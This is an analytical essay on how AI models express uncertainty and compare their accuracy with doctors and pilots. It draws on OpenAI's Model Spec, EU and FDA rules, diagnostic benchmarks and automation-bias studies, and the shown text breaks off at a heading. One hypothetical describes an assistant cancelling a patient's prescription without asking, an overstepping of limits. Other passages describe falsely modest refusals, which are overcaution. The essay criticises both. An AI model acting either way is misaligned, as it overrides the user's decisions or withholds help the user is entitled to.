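OpenAI's rule of thumb was to express uncertainty whenever it would, or should, influence what the user does. The less sure the assistant is and the worse the consequences of an error, the more explicit it should be. OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes, from best to worst:

1. a right answer given with confidence
2. a right answer given with a hedge
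3. no answer at all
4. a wrong answer given with a hedge
5. a wrong answer given with confidence

This ranking rewards discrimination. An assistant that hedges everything turns all its best outcomes into second-best ones, and an assistant that hedges nothing turns all its errors into the worst kind. But a ranking alone can't tell the assistant how sure it must be before it drops the hedge. That depends on how much better or worse each outcome is. Take two questions with invented values:

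| | Confident right | Hedged right | No answer | Hedged wrong | Confident wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does the library open? | 10 | 8 | 0 | −6 | −20 |
| Can I take clarithromycin with warfarin? | 10 | 8 | 0 | −20 | −60 |

If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, the assistant does better to answer the library question without a hedge when

$$10p - 20(1-p) > 8p - 6(1-p)$$

which means when *p* is above 87.5%. Between 43% and 87.5% it should hedge, and below 43% it should give no answer. On the drug question, it needs to be more than 95% sure to drop the hedge and more than 71% sure to answer at all. Both sets of values fit OpenAI's ranking perfectly.

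The values also depend on who is asking. A pharmacologist will catch many wrong answers before they do any harm, so the assistant can give her a tentative answer that it should keep from a patient. OpenAI's rule allows for this because it refers to consequences for the user, but the ranking does not account for the user's ability to spot a mistake.

OpenAI told its models to express uncertainty in conversational language and to avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless a user or developer explicitly asked for them. When the assistant's best guess has a decent chance of being wrong, OpenAI suggested "I think", "I believe" or "It might be".

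This default makes it hard for users to decide when to defer to an assistant. A family doctor who is right 80% of the time should follow an assistant that is 85% likely to be right and ignore one that is 60% likely to be right, if she has nothing else to go on. Either assistant could say "I think", so she can't distinguish the two cases from that phrase alone. She can ask for a number, and the assistant should then give one, but a patient who has never heard of calibration is unlikely to ask.

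OpenAI gives no reason for the default, but there is a reasonable one. "85%" looks like a measurement, so if the model is badly calibrated, a false number may mislead people more than a vague word. How people interpret verbal hedges is a question for experiments. A comparison could avoid the problem. "On questions like this I'm right about as often as a hospital pharmacist" is ordinary language and more informative than "I think", but unlike "I think", it requires evidence about how often hospital pharmacists are right.

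### Advice reserved for professionals

OpenAI asked its models to give information on sensitive matters such as medicine, law and money, but not definitive advice that "would be best given by a licensed professional". They should also include a short disclaimer, a suggestion to seek qualified help when appropriate, or both. In one example, a user gets dizzy on standing up. The model should explain that a drop in blood pressure is the typical cause, list what can bring it on, and recommend seeing a doctor if the dizziness is sudden or frequent. It breaks the rule if it says "You have orthostatic hypotension". It also breaks the rule if it tells an investor little more than that it isn't a licensed adviser.

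Referring a patient to a doctor implies a comparison between the assistant and the doctor. OpenAI settled that comparison in advance, based on the doctor's licence rather than on accuracy. Even if the assistant is right more often, there are good reasons for the referral, because a doctor can examine the patient, read her notes and be held responsible for the decision. OpenAI also lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals, so liability may be part of the reason. A patient told to see her doctor can't tell which of these reasons applies, and she will probably assume that the doctor knows better.

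The rule makes no explicit exception for users who are licensed professionals. "When appropriate" leaves some room not to refer the pharmacologist to someone with the same expertise. But the rule ranks at developer level, so only the maker of an app, such as one built for clinicians, can switch it off, not the user. OpenAI recognises that users may find excessive disclaimers condescending, but its guideline against them ranks lower, so the rule would override it in a conflict.

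### The revision of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it did this because smarter models take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

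*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists a principle on helping users understand and decide for themselves among the additions to the spec. In 2025 OpenAI already wanted its models to help users build tools for themselves instead of making decisions for them. It put this in a section about emotional attachment and relationships, whereas agency is now one of the values meant to guide everything else.

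In the new text, OpenAI also warns against two opposite failures (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). A model that follows instructions only literally, or aims for immediate approval, fails people in the cases they didn't foresee. A model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". OpenAI instead wants the model to raise relevant information and overlooked consequences, help the person reflect, and not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made.

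The warning is mostly about what people want. It is much less clear how it applies to matters of fact, such as the fact that clarithromycin strengthens the effect of warfarin. An assistant that tells a patient its warning about this interaction is more likely to be right than her guess gives her a reason to change her mind, without substituting its judgment for hers. It would be substituting its judgment if it had access to her pharmacy account and cancelled the prescription without asking, however good that judgment was.

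### A comparison claim as a test case

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations point the same way, so the examples don't show the model or the reader what to do in a hard case. If he is right, these examples fall short of OpenAI's own standard, since OpenAI said in March 2026 that its examples often use a hard prompt near an important decision boundary.

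Comparison claims are a good test of this criticism, and some of the 2025 examples already have the weakness. "You have orthostatic hypotension" is an overconfident diagnosis from one symptom, and the assistant giving it has no licence. Either fault would rule it out, so the example can't show what an assistant should do when it is unlicensed but nearly certain and right. In another example, a user asks whether to leave her boyfriend, and the approved answer begins by telling her that only she can decide. The assistant has never met him, and the choice is hers anyway. An assistant that learned from this to answer "only you can decide" about warfarin would be falsely modest and possibly dangerous.

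Not all the examples are like this. OpenAI also used two questions about MD5 hashes, strings of characters that a computer calculates from a piece of text. The assistant should give the hash of "hello", which appears all over the web, but for "gremlin" it should say that it isn't sure and recommend a proper tool. The requests look the same, but the assistant is reliable only on the first, so the limit is real. Recommending the tool implies, correctly, that the tool is better at this than the assistant. That claim is easy to make because nobody disputes it and it doesn't challenge anyone's authority.

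The family doctor's question is harder. Suppose good tests show that the assistant catches more drug interactions than family doctors do. She plans to prescribe clarithromycin with an extra blood test, the assistant would advise a different antibiotic, and she asks which of them to trust. Honesty favours telling her about the tests, and respect for her agency favours leaving the choice to her. Care, which for OpenAI includes following professional norms, perhaps favours deferring to her, since she is responsible for the patient. Avoiding harm favours the safer plan, but she and the assistant disagree about which plan is safer.

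Part of this conflict can be resolved. OpenAI counted concealing relevant facts as a possible form of steering, so staying silent about the test results wouldn't be neutral. The assistant can tell the doctor about its record, explain its objection to her plan, mention that it hasn't seen the patient's notes, and leave the decision to her. This is honest, respects her agency, and gives her more information than "trust your clinical judgment" or "trust me" would.

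The conflict is much harder to avoid with the patient. If the assistant warns against the antibiotic her doctor prescribed and says its own advice is more likely to be right than his, it has in effect told her not to take the tablets. When the two disagree, a claim about which is more reliable works as medical advice, so the higher-ranking rule on professional advice applies. But if the assistant therefore says nothing about its record, she might think the doctor is safer to trust. The best answer is probably to explain the interaction and urge her to call the doctor or a pharmacist today, before the next dose, with a specific question about it. That way she doesn't have to choose between the two on reputation alone.

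The rules also leave open how hard the assistant should press. In 2025 OpenAI wanted the model to note its concern briefly and respectfully, then respect the user's decision "once the user understands the concern". In its example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the assistant mentions the scientific consensus and adds that it isn't there to persuade anyone. That user loses nothing by being wrong. If the patient replies that it must be fine because a doctor prescribed it, she has heard the warning but may not have understood it, so one more attempt seems justified, though a third and fourth would be nagging.

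### What European and American regulators require

The Spec governs what a model tells a user in conversation, while regulators mostly govern what a system's maker must tell the people or organisations that use it.

The main requirements of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit, and AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. Under Article 13, the provider must supply instructions that state the system's accuracy in testing, the accuracy users can expect, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the provider must also report performance for particular groups of people. This is more useful than an average alone, since a hospital could learn that a drug checker does worse on patients with kidney disease. But the information goes to the hospital, which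 may not pass it on to the doctor using the system, and the provider doesn't have to report how doctors do on the same cases.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and disregard or override it. Those people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. This requirement is weak, because people can know about the bias and still have it. The article has no matching requirement about under-reliance, which was the bigger problem for many of the clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' data.

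The original Act applied these articles to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On that timetable, neither article applies yet. A general-purpose assistant that answers a question about warfarin may not count as high-risk, because the classification depends largely on what the provider intends the system for.

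In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. Among other conditions, the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software to make decisions about a patient. In its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language the software's purpose, its inputs, the logic and data behind it, and the results of any validation. In the revision, the FDA relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

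The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients, who usually can't review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA therefore treats patients and professionals differently, for much the same reason that an assistant would when honestly comparing its ability with theirs.

Among professionals, though, the condition does not distinguish by skill. Both the pharmacologist and a family doctor can independently review the basis for a warning. The pharmacologist can notice that it ignores the patient's kidney function. The family doctor, with a full waiting room, may find nothing wrong and follow or reject the warning much as she would have without reading the basis.

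## Tests of AI against professionals and what they allow an assistant to claim

An assistant can truthfully tell a family doctor that it catches more drug interactions than she does only if it has both its own score and the score of doctors like her on the same cases. Most AI benchmarks provide only the AI's score. A few recent studies have given the same work to AI and to professionals, but some people have drawn much broader conclusions from them than the tests support.

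### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* since 2017 into a diagnostic exercise. A doctor or an AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file acts as "gatekeeper" and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If someone orders a test that the original case report doesn't mention, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test wouldn't help. Another model marks the diagnosis out of five. A four or five counts as right, since the patient's treatment would be much the same as with the correct diagnosis.

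Microsoft's system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One of these doctors ranks the likely diseases, and another argues against the leading theory. The most accurate version ran on OpenAI's o3 and got 85.5% of cases right. Twenty-one doctors from the US and UK averaged 19.9%, and the best reached 41%.

All 21 doctors were generalists, mostly in primary care, and each worked alone. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online medical source. This was reasonable, since the original cases are online and a doctor could have looked up the answers. But doctors look things up all the time, and a family doctor would normally refer a patient with a case this strange to a specialist. The doctors spent only 11.8 minutes on each case. They had no time limit, but Nori and colleagues asked them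 to complete as many cases as possible, which may have hurried them.

The doctors saw only the 56 newest cases, while the AI's score covers all 304. This difference doesn't explain the gap, because the AI systems tended to do better on the newest cases. Memorised answers are also unlikely to explain it, since the journal published most of those 56 cases after the models' training data ended.

In October 2026 Microsoft published a new version of the study in *Science*, with GPT-5 in place of o3. This time some doctors could use textbooks and online references. Microsoft also added 325 more typical cases from emergency departments. *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the new scores, shown here with those from 2025.

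| Test | MAI-DxO | Doctors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, journal cases, doctors without references | 85.5% | 19.9% | 4.3 |
| 2026, journal cases, doctors without references | 83.2% | 22.3% | 3.7 |
| 2026, journal cases, doctors with references | 83.2% | 36.1% | 2.3 |
| 2026, emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% | 1.7 |

The system's score hardly changes from row to row, but its advantage falls from 4.3 times the doctors' score to 1.7 times, almost entirely because the doctors did better with references and better still on more typical cases. The system is still far ahead in every row. But "four times as accurate as doctors" describes a comparison with generalists working without references on some of the hardest cases in medicine, a situation few patients will ever face.

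GPT-5 without the panel got 78.9% of the journal cases right, so most of the lead over doctors comes from the language model itself. The result is therefore more relevant to ordinary chat assistants than if the panel had produced most of the lead.

### Cheaper, or more accurate, or both

Nori and colleagues also estimated the cost of each diagnosis. They charged $300 for each visit, in which the doctor or AI could ask any number of questions, and priced the tests from a large American health system's 2023 price list. The doctors spent an average of $2,963 per case. The version of MAI-DxO that scored 85.5% spent $7,184 per case, while a version with a budget scored 79.9% and spent about $2,400.

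Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), gives the system's score as "up to 85%" and says it reaches the correct diagnosis more cost-effectively than physicians. That claim is defensible if "cost-effectively" refers to the cost of each correct diagnosis, which was about $8,400 for the system and $14,900 for the physicians. But a reader, especially a patient thinking of her own bill, could easily conclude that the version that scored 85% was also cheaper per patient, when it cost more than twice as much as the physicians did.

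In the 2026 version, the system again cost more than the doctors when it had no budget limit ($5,431 against $4,725). With the tightest budget that Antipov reports, the cost fell to $1,303, while accuracy fell only to 79.6%. An assistant could truthfully say that this version was cheaper and more accurate than the doctors in the test. The prices leave out the patient's discomfort, travel and wait for results.

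A gap that matters more for everyday use is that every patient in the journal cases was ill, so the test can't show how often the system would report a disease in a healthy person. Suppose ten in every 1,000 tired people who visit a family doctor have a serious illness, and the system correctly identifies eight of them. If it also reports a serious illness in 10% of the other 990, it raises 99 false alarms alongside those eight correct diagnoses, but at 1% it raises only about ten. A family doctor would need to know which rate is closer to the truth before using the system on her ordinary patients, and the 83% result on journal cases doesn't measure that.

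Microsoft also didn't compare the system with specialists or hospital teams, who would handle most of these cases in practice. Nori and colleagues ask whether to compare a system this broad with one doctor or a whole team. The answer depends on what care the user could otherwise get. Comparison with a lone generalist is about right for someone in a remote village with one general practitioner, but it overstates the AI's advantage for someone whose doctor can refer her to a university hospital.

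### Diagnosis and treatment

In a separate study published in *Science* in April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave a preview version of OpenAI's o1 model the records of real emergency patients, without cleaning up the data first. According to Reason's *AI Is Already Beating Human Doctors in Medical Tests* (2026), o1 named the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 67.1% of patients at triage, when staff first assess how urgent a case is. Two experienced doctors did so for 55.3% and 50%. Two other doctors marked the answers without knowing who had written them.

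This is better evidence about ordinary hospital work than the journal cases, and o1 is now an old model. But two doctors are a small sample, and their scores differed by five points, almost half of o1's lead over the better one.

In The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026), the physician Andrew Parsons argues that doctors are still better than AI at weighing treatments. Language models are good at putting patients into diagnostic categories because medical texts link each disease with its typical symptoms. Choosing a treatment means deciding what matters most for a particular patient, often with much still uncertain.

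The argument is plausible, but one result in the April study points the other way. The researchers gave o1 five written cases and asked what to do next. According to Reason, it scored 89% on average, and doctors scored 34%. Five cases are very few, and a written case leaves out much of what makes treatment hard, such as a patient who hates blood tests or won't remember a new dosing schedule. So it would be premature for an assistant to tell users that it chooses treatments better or worse than doctors do.

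Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) quotes the April study's researchers warning that a model may get the top diagnosis right and still make unnecessary suggestions. A score for diagnosis alone wouldn't reflect those suggestions.

Even "diagnosis" covers more than one skill. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao and colleagues, who found that models were very accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at differential diagnosis, which means listing the diseases that could explain the symptoms. This is compatible with o1's strong showing at triage, when doctors know least about the patient. An AI can do worse early in a case than late in it and still have its biggest lead over doctors early on, if doctors struggle even more with so little information.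 A claim about how an AI compares with doctors therefore requires the doctors' scores as well as the AI's.

In the question about clarithromycin and warfarin, the family doctor and the pharmacologist disagree only about treatment. The patient does not need a diagnosis, and the interaction between the drugs is well known. An assistant could not settle the disagreement by citing Microsoft's 83%, because that figure comes from a test of diagnosis.

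### Office work

The widest comparison outside medicine is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of tasks from OpenAI. The tasks come from the real work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

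By October 2025 the best models were approaching the experts in work quality, and scores had been rising at a roughly steady rate. An assistant that still said "I'm not quite as good as an experienced professional" because of that result would now be relying on evidence more than a year old. Models have improved a great deal since then, so it would probably be underselling itself on tasks like these.

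A blind comparison shows which piece of work experts prefer, but not how bad the rejected one is. Suppose experts prefer the AI's work on 55 of 100 tasks and the professional's on 45. If the AI's 45 losses mostly come from clumsy layout, a client should usually choose the AI. If five of them contain an error that would make the client lose her house, she probably shouldn't, although the score is the same. An assistant that quotes a win rate to a client should also describe its worst failures.

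The total is also an average over 44 occupations, so a nurse or an accountant needs the figure for her own field.

Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better with more background on the task, more computing effort and better supporting software. A user who types one line into a free app gives the model much less to work with, so she shouldn't expect results as good as the benchmark's. This problem is probably more serious for the medical tests.

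### When members of the public use the AI

Microsoft's gatekeeper is an unusually good source of information. It has the whole case file, answers in clinical language and can supply the result of any test. When someone asks an assistant about her own health, she has to provide the information herself.

In a randomised study led from Oxford, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify the conditions that might be responsible and choose the right level of care, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some worked with one of three language models, and a control group worked without them. The models did well when they handled the scenarios alone. But the people who used them chose the right level of care no more often than the control group and were worse at identifying the relevant conditions, according to the summary in *Exploring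 patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024).

Users left out details the model needed and had trouble using its suggestions. The woman on warfarin could make either mistake. She might ask whether clarithromycin is safe with "my heart tablets" and never mention warfarin. Or she might name it, get a list of six possible problems with bleeding fourth, and decide to watch only for the upset stomach listed first.

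Some invented figures show how quickly such losses add up. Suppose 70% of users mention the crucial detail, the model gives the right warning 95% of the time when it has that detail and never without it, and 60% of those who get the warning act on it. Then

$$0.70 \times 0.95 \times 0.60 \approx 0.40$$

so only 40% of users end up doing the right thing, with a model that is right 95% of the time. A perfect model would raise this to just 42%. If the assistant asked a follow-up question and 95% of users then gave the detail, the total would rise to 54%. If it also put the main warning first, in plain words, and 90% then acted on it, the total would be 81%. For a model that is already this accurate, better conversation would help users far more than better medical knowledge.

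The participants in Bean and colleagues' study were reading about someone else's symptoms, so they may have left out details that a real patient would mention at once. A real patient may also be frightened or in pain, and newer models may ask better questions. So the study can't show how far today's users fall short of what a model scores alone, but it does show that this score is a poor guide to how well people will do with the model's help. The same can be true for doctors. A 2024 trial with 50 physicians found that access to a model that did well alone didn't significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning.

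Microsoft is planning a study in which patients at Beth Israel Deaconess will talk to MAI-DxO themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Researchers will compare the system's assessments with those of doctors who evaluate the patients independently. The study should show whether the system can get the information it needs from a real person, but not whether patients who act on its answers alone would make better decisions.

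### What a truthful claim has to include

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object to the way people turned Microsoft's first results into the claim that AI is better than human doctors. An assistant could easily repeat that claim to a user: "AI is four times better than doctors at diagnosis." To make it truthful, the assistant has to add:

- **the task**, because naming a disease is different from choosing a treatment;
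- **the professionals**, because Microsoft tested generalists and no specialists;
- **their tools**, because the doctors who could use references scored 36% and those who couldn't scored 22%;
- **the kind of case**, because the doctors did much better on emergency cases than on journal cases;
- **the date and the AI system**, because both models and doctors' working habits change;
- **who supplied the information**, because a patient can't answer questions as well as a gatekeeper with the full file.

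A version that meets these conditions could be:

> In a Microsoft study from October 2026, a system running on GPT-5 found the right diagnosis in 83% of very difficult written cases. General doctors working alone, with textbooks and the internet, found it in 36%. The system could get any test result it asked for, which I can't do. The study didn't include specialists or test how well anyone chose treatments.

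This claim is less exciting but still strong. A patient whose generalist has been puzzled by her symptoms for months could reasonably act on it by showing her doctor the assistant's suggestions or asking for a referral.

False modesty needs the same treatment. Suppose an emergency doctor has just admitted a patient with confusing symptoms and asks the assistant whether its list of possible diagnoses is worth her time. It replies, "I'm only an AI, so you should trust your clinical judgment." The April study supports a better answer:

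> Probably, yes. In a study of real emergency patients published in April 2026, an older OpenAI model, working from the hospital's records, named the right diagnosis or one very close to it for 67% of patients at triage. Two experienced doctors did so for 55% and 50%. Nobody has run that test on me, and you can examine the patient, so I suggest comparing my list with your own before you settle on a diagnosis.

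The assistant doesn't tell the doctor to follow its list over her own. A lead over two doctors at one hospital is good evidence that the list is worth reading, but weak evidence about this particular doctor, and an average doesn't show who is right about this patient.

Few people would read answers as long as these two before every reply. The assistant can usually leave out the conditions that the user's situation meets and keep the rest. A generalist with an undiagnosed patient and a shelf of textbooks doesn't need to hear that the study was about generalists with textbooks, but a cardiologist does, because she might otherwise think the 36% applied to cardiologists.

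None of these studies provides a figure for the family doctor who asks about clarithromycin. The assistant can say, "I don't have a fair comparison between us on this kind of decision", and then explain which facts about the patient would change its advice, so that she can check them against the notes.

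## Experiments with pilots and other operators of automated systems

An assistant can list the facts a family doctor should check, but she may still not check them. Psychologists began measuring this problem in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, when onboard computers were taking over jobs such as planning routes and diagnosing faults.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, divide automation bias into two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, someone misses a problem because the machine didn't warn them. In a *commission error*, someone follows a wrong warning or instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. A doctor makes an omission error if an assistant reviews a prescription without mentioning a drug interaction and she assumes there is none. She makes a commission error if the assistant wrongly tells her to stop a safe drug and she does so, although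 the reference book on her desk contradicts it.

### The false fire warning

Mosier and colleagues gave airline pilots opportunities to make both errors in a flight simulator. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, and the warning system falsely warned of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them that five other indicators could show a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

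When they had time to think, these pilots rejected the argument that the shutdown was justified because ignoring a real fire is much worse than losing an engine unnecessarily. Some pilots in the study also remembered seeing signs that the simulator had never shown, so asking people whether they checked is a poor way to find out.

Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt personally accountable did check more and make fewer errors. That could simply mean that careful people feel responsible, so reminding a doctor that the decision is hers may not make her more careful.

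### The same events with and without an aid

All these pilots had the warning system, so the study couldn't show how they would have done without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made that comparison in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the results in more detail.

Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to watch four gauges and a map and press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. This happened 100 times. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. It was right 88 times, missed six events and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges and map were always right.

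| Average number handled correctly | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events where its instruction was wrong | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce and followed 65% of its wrong instructions. The students without it missed 3% of the same events. The "about 6" is the total minus the other figures, and it is high because the students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow. The 3% is slightly too low, since Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event, even pressing the wrong button, as noticing it.

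The aid still improved the students' total by five points, but they ended up almost exactly as accurate as the aid itself, which was right 88% of the time. If they had kept its benefits and handled its 12 failures as well as the students without it did, they would have scored about 95%.

The researchers had in effect told the students, truthfully, that the gauges were more reliable than the aid. All 40 students later recalled that the gauges were accurate, and only three thought the aid was perfect. On average, they guessed that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They knew which source to trust in a conflict, but often failed to notice the conflict or act on it. Overestimating the aid therefore doesn't explain why they followed its wrong instructions.

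The participants were students earning course credit, and pressing a wrong button in a simulator has no real consequences. The false fire warning suggests that professionals make the same kind of error, but the 65% figure may not apply to them.

### Instructions, training and a second person

Skitka's next experiment tested some obvious remedies on 144 students, who worked in equal numbers of one-person and two-person crews. Some students were told that they *could* check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and others that they *must*. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

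The "Verify" prompt had no detectable effect on either type of error. Adding a second person had none either, though the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to do. Only training on the errors helped, and only with commission errors. Students with this training followed 43% of wrong instructions, compared with 64% for students told that they could check and 55% for students told that they must. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the "must check" instruction.

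An assistant's standard reminder to check important information closely resembles the "Verify" prompt. The training result is more encouraging for the European rule that overseers of high-risk AI should be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness reduced commission errors by about a third but did not change omission errors.

### Complacency and bias as effects of attention

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews this research and argues that complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little, and automation bias both depend on attention. Psychologists had mostly treated the two separately. People with several tasks shift attention from the one the machine is handling to the others. This is often sensible, since nobody can watch everything and most of the time nothing goes wrong. But with each uneventful hour, people become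 more convinced that checking is unnecessary, so they check even less.

People can also look at information without taking it in. In some experiments, people called up a reading that contradicted the machine's advice and still followed the advice. Parasuraman and Manzey compare this to drivers who look at a cyclist and don't see her. A record that a doctor opened a patient's kidney results therefore doesn't show that she took them in.

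They conclude that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Practice doesn't cure complacency. Training or instructions can't prevent automation bias, although Skitka's training did reduce it. People also check more after training in which they see the machine fail, probably because a failure they have experienced is harder to forget than a warning.

Alberdi (2009) objects that even the term "over-reliance" can suggest the wrong cause and therefore the wrong remedy. Training might correct someone's inflated opinion of a machine, but Skitka's students didn't have one. An aid that pointed them to the gauge that contradicted it would probably have helped them more than one that made more modest claims about its ability.

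### One overall figure, or confidence in each judgment

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can both cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift, but they call for nearly opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis can make things worse. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a decision aid for this problem with 30 instructor pilots, each of whom flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator.

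McGuirl and Sarter told half the pilots only that the aid was right 70% of the time. The other half saw a display of the aid's confidence as it changed between 89%, 50% and 25%. The first group was in effect using Assistant A from earlier, which gives 70% to everything, while the second could tell the aid's better judgments from its worse ones.

The pilots who saw the changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Price (2012) reports in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* that the pilots with only the overall figure made twice as many errors and that they were more likely to follow wrong advice, especially when they were busy.

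Some simple arithmetic shows why the display could help so much. Suppose the aid shows 89% confidence in 65% of cases, 50% in 15% and 25% in 20%, that these figures are accurate, and that the ice is always on either the wings or the tail. A pilot who always follows it is right about 70% of the time:

$$0.65 \times 0.89 + 0.15 \times 0.50 + 0.20 \times 0.25 \approx 0.70$$

If an operator does the opposite of what the aid suggests whenever its confidence is 25%, she is right in 75% of those cases, and her overall accuracy rises by ten points to about 80%. The aid's diagnoses haven't changed, so the gain comes only from knowing when to reject them.

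The experiment had no group without the aid, so it can't show whether either version was better than no aid. It also didn't establish how much attention the display took. Once per session a piece of equipment failed, and every pilot in both groups missed the failure. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the display added no burden, but Price points out that a test everyone fails can't reveal a difference.

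In Price's own experiment, by contrast, confidence displays had no detectable effect. People chose prescription drug plans with an aid that showed its confidence in one of several ways, including numbers, bars and cartoon-like faces. Their trust and decisions did not differ detectably from those of people who saw no confidence display. Price doubts that they used the information. Comparing many plans is already hard work, and a confidence figure is one more thing to think about. What people ask assistants to do is more like choosing a drug plan than landing an icy aircraft, so McGuirl and Sarter's result is good evidence that displaying changing confidence *can* help, but not that it usually will.

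### Explaining why an aid makes mistakes

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, tested how explaining why an automated aid might err affects people's trust in it. Students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated detector. They trusted the detector at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable one, which is likely to make people rely on it too little. Students who had learned why it might err, for instance because shadows can look like a human figure, trusted it more and relied on it more.

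The explanation also increased trust and reliance when they weren't warranted. It made errors seem understandable without helping the students spot them. McGuirl and Sarter's display changed from case to case, so pilots could use it to decide when to follow the aid. A general explanation mostly raises or lowers trust in all cases.

An assistant that tells a doctor "I sometimes make mistakes because patients leave things out" may therefore lead her to trust it more than she should. If it instead says "You haven't told me the patient's kidney function, and it could change my answer," it also explains a possible error, but the doctor can act on this explanation before she decides.

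### Information or instructions

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001), an earlier icing study, compared an aid that described the problem with one that told pilots what to do about it. Twenty-seven pilots flew 20 approaches each, nine with each version and nine with no aid. Both versions helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with instructions and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, describing the problem may be safer where the stakes are high.

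In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested 32 professional pilots with four versions of a tool for choosing an airport when a flight can't reach its destination. One recommended up to three airports after an emergency began. Another highlighted possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight but made no recommendations. A third did both, and the fourth had no AI. The continuous highlights helped pilots think about matters the system didn't cover, and the combined version led to faster decisions. Zhang and colleagues had also expected less over-reliance, but the benefits they emphasise are in pilots' reasoning and speed.

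An equivalent assistant for the family doctor would point out the warfarin and the missing kidney results while she is still considering antibiotics, before it recommends one. She would then have her own view to compare with the recommendation. This takes longer than reading an answer, and a patient who doesn't know what to do with a kidney result may still need an instruction.

### Keeping pilots able to fly

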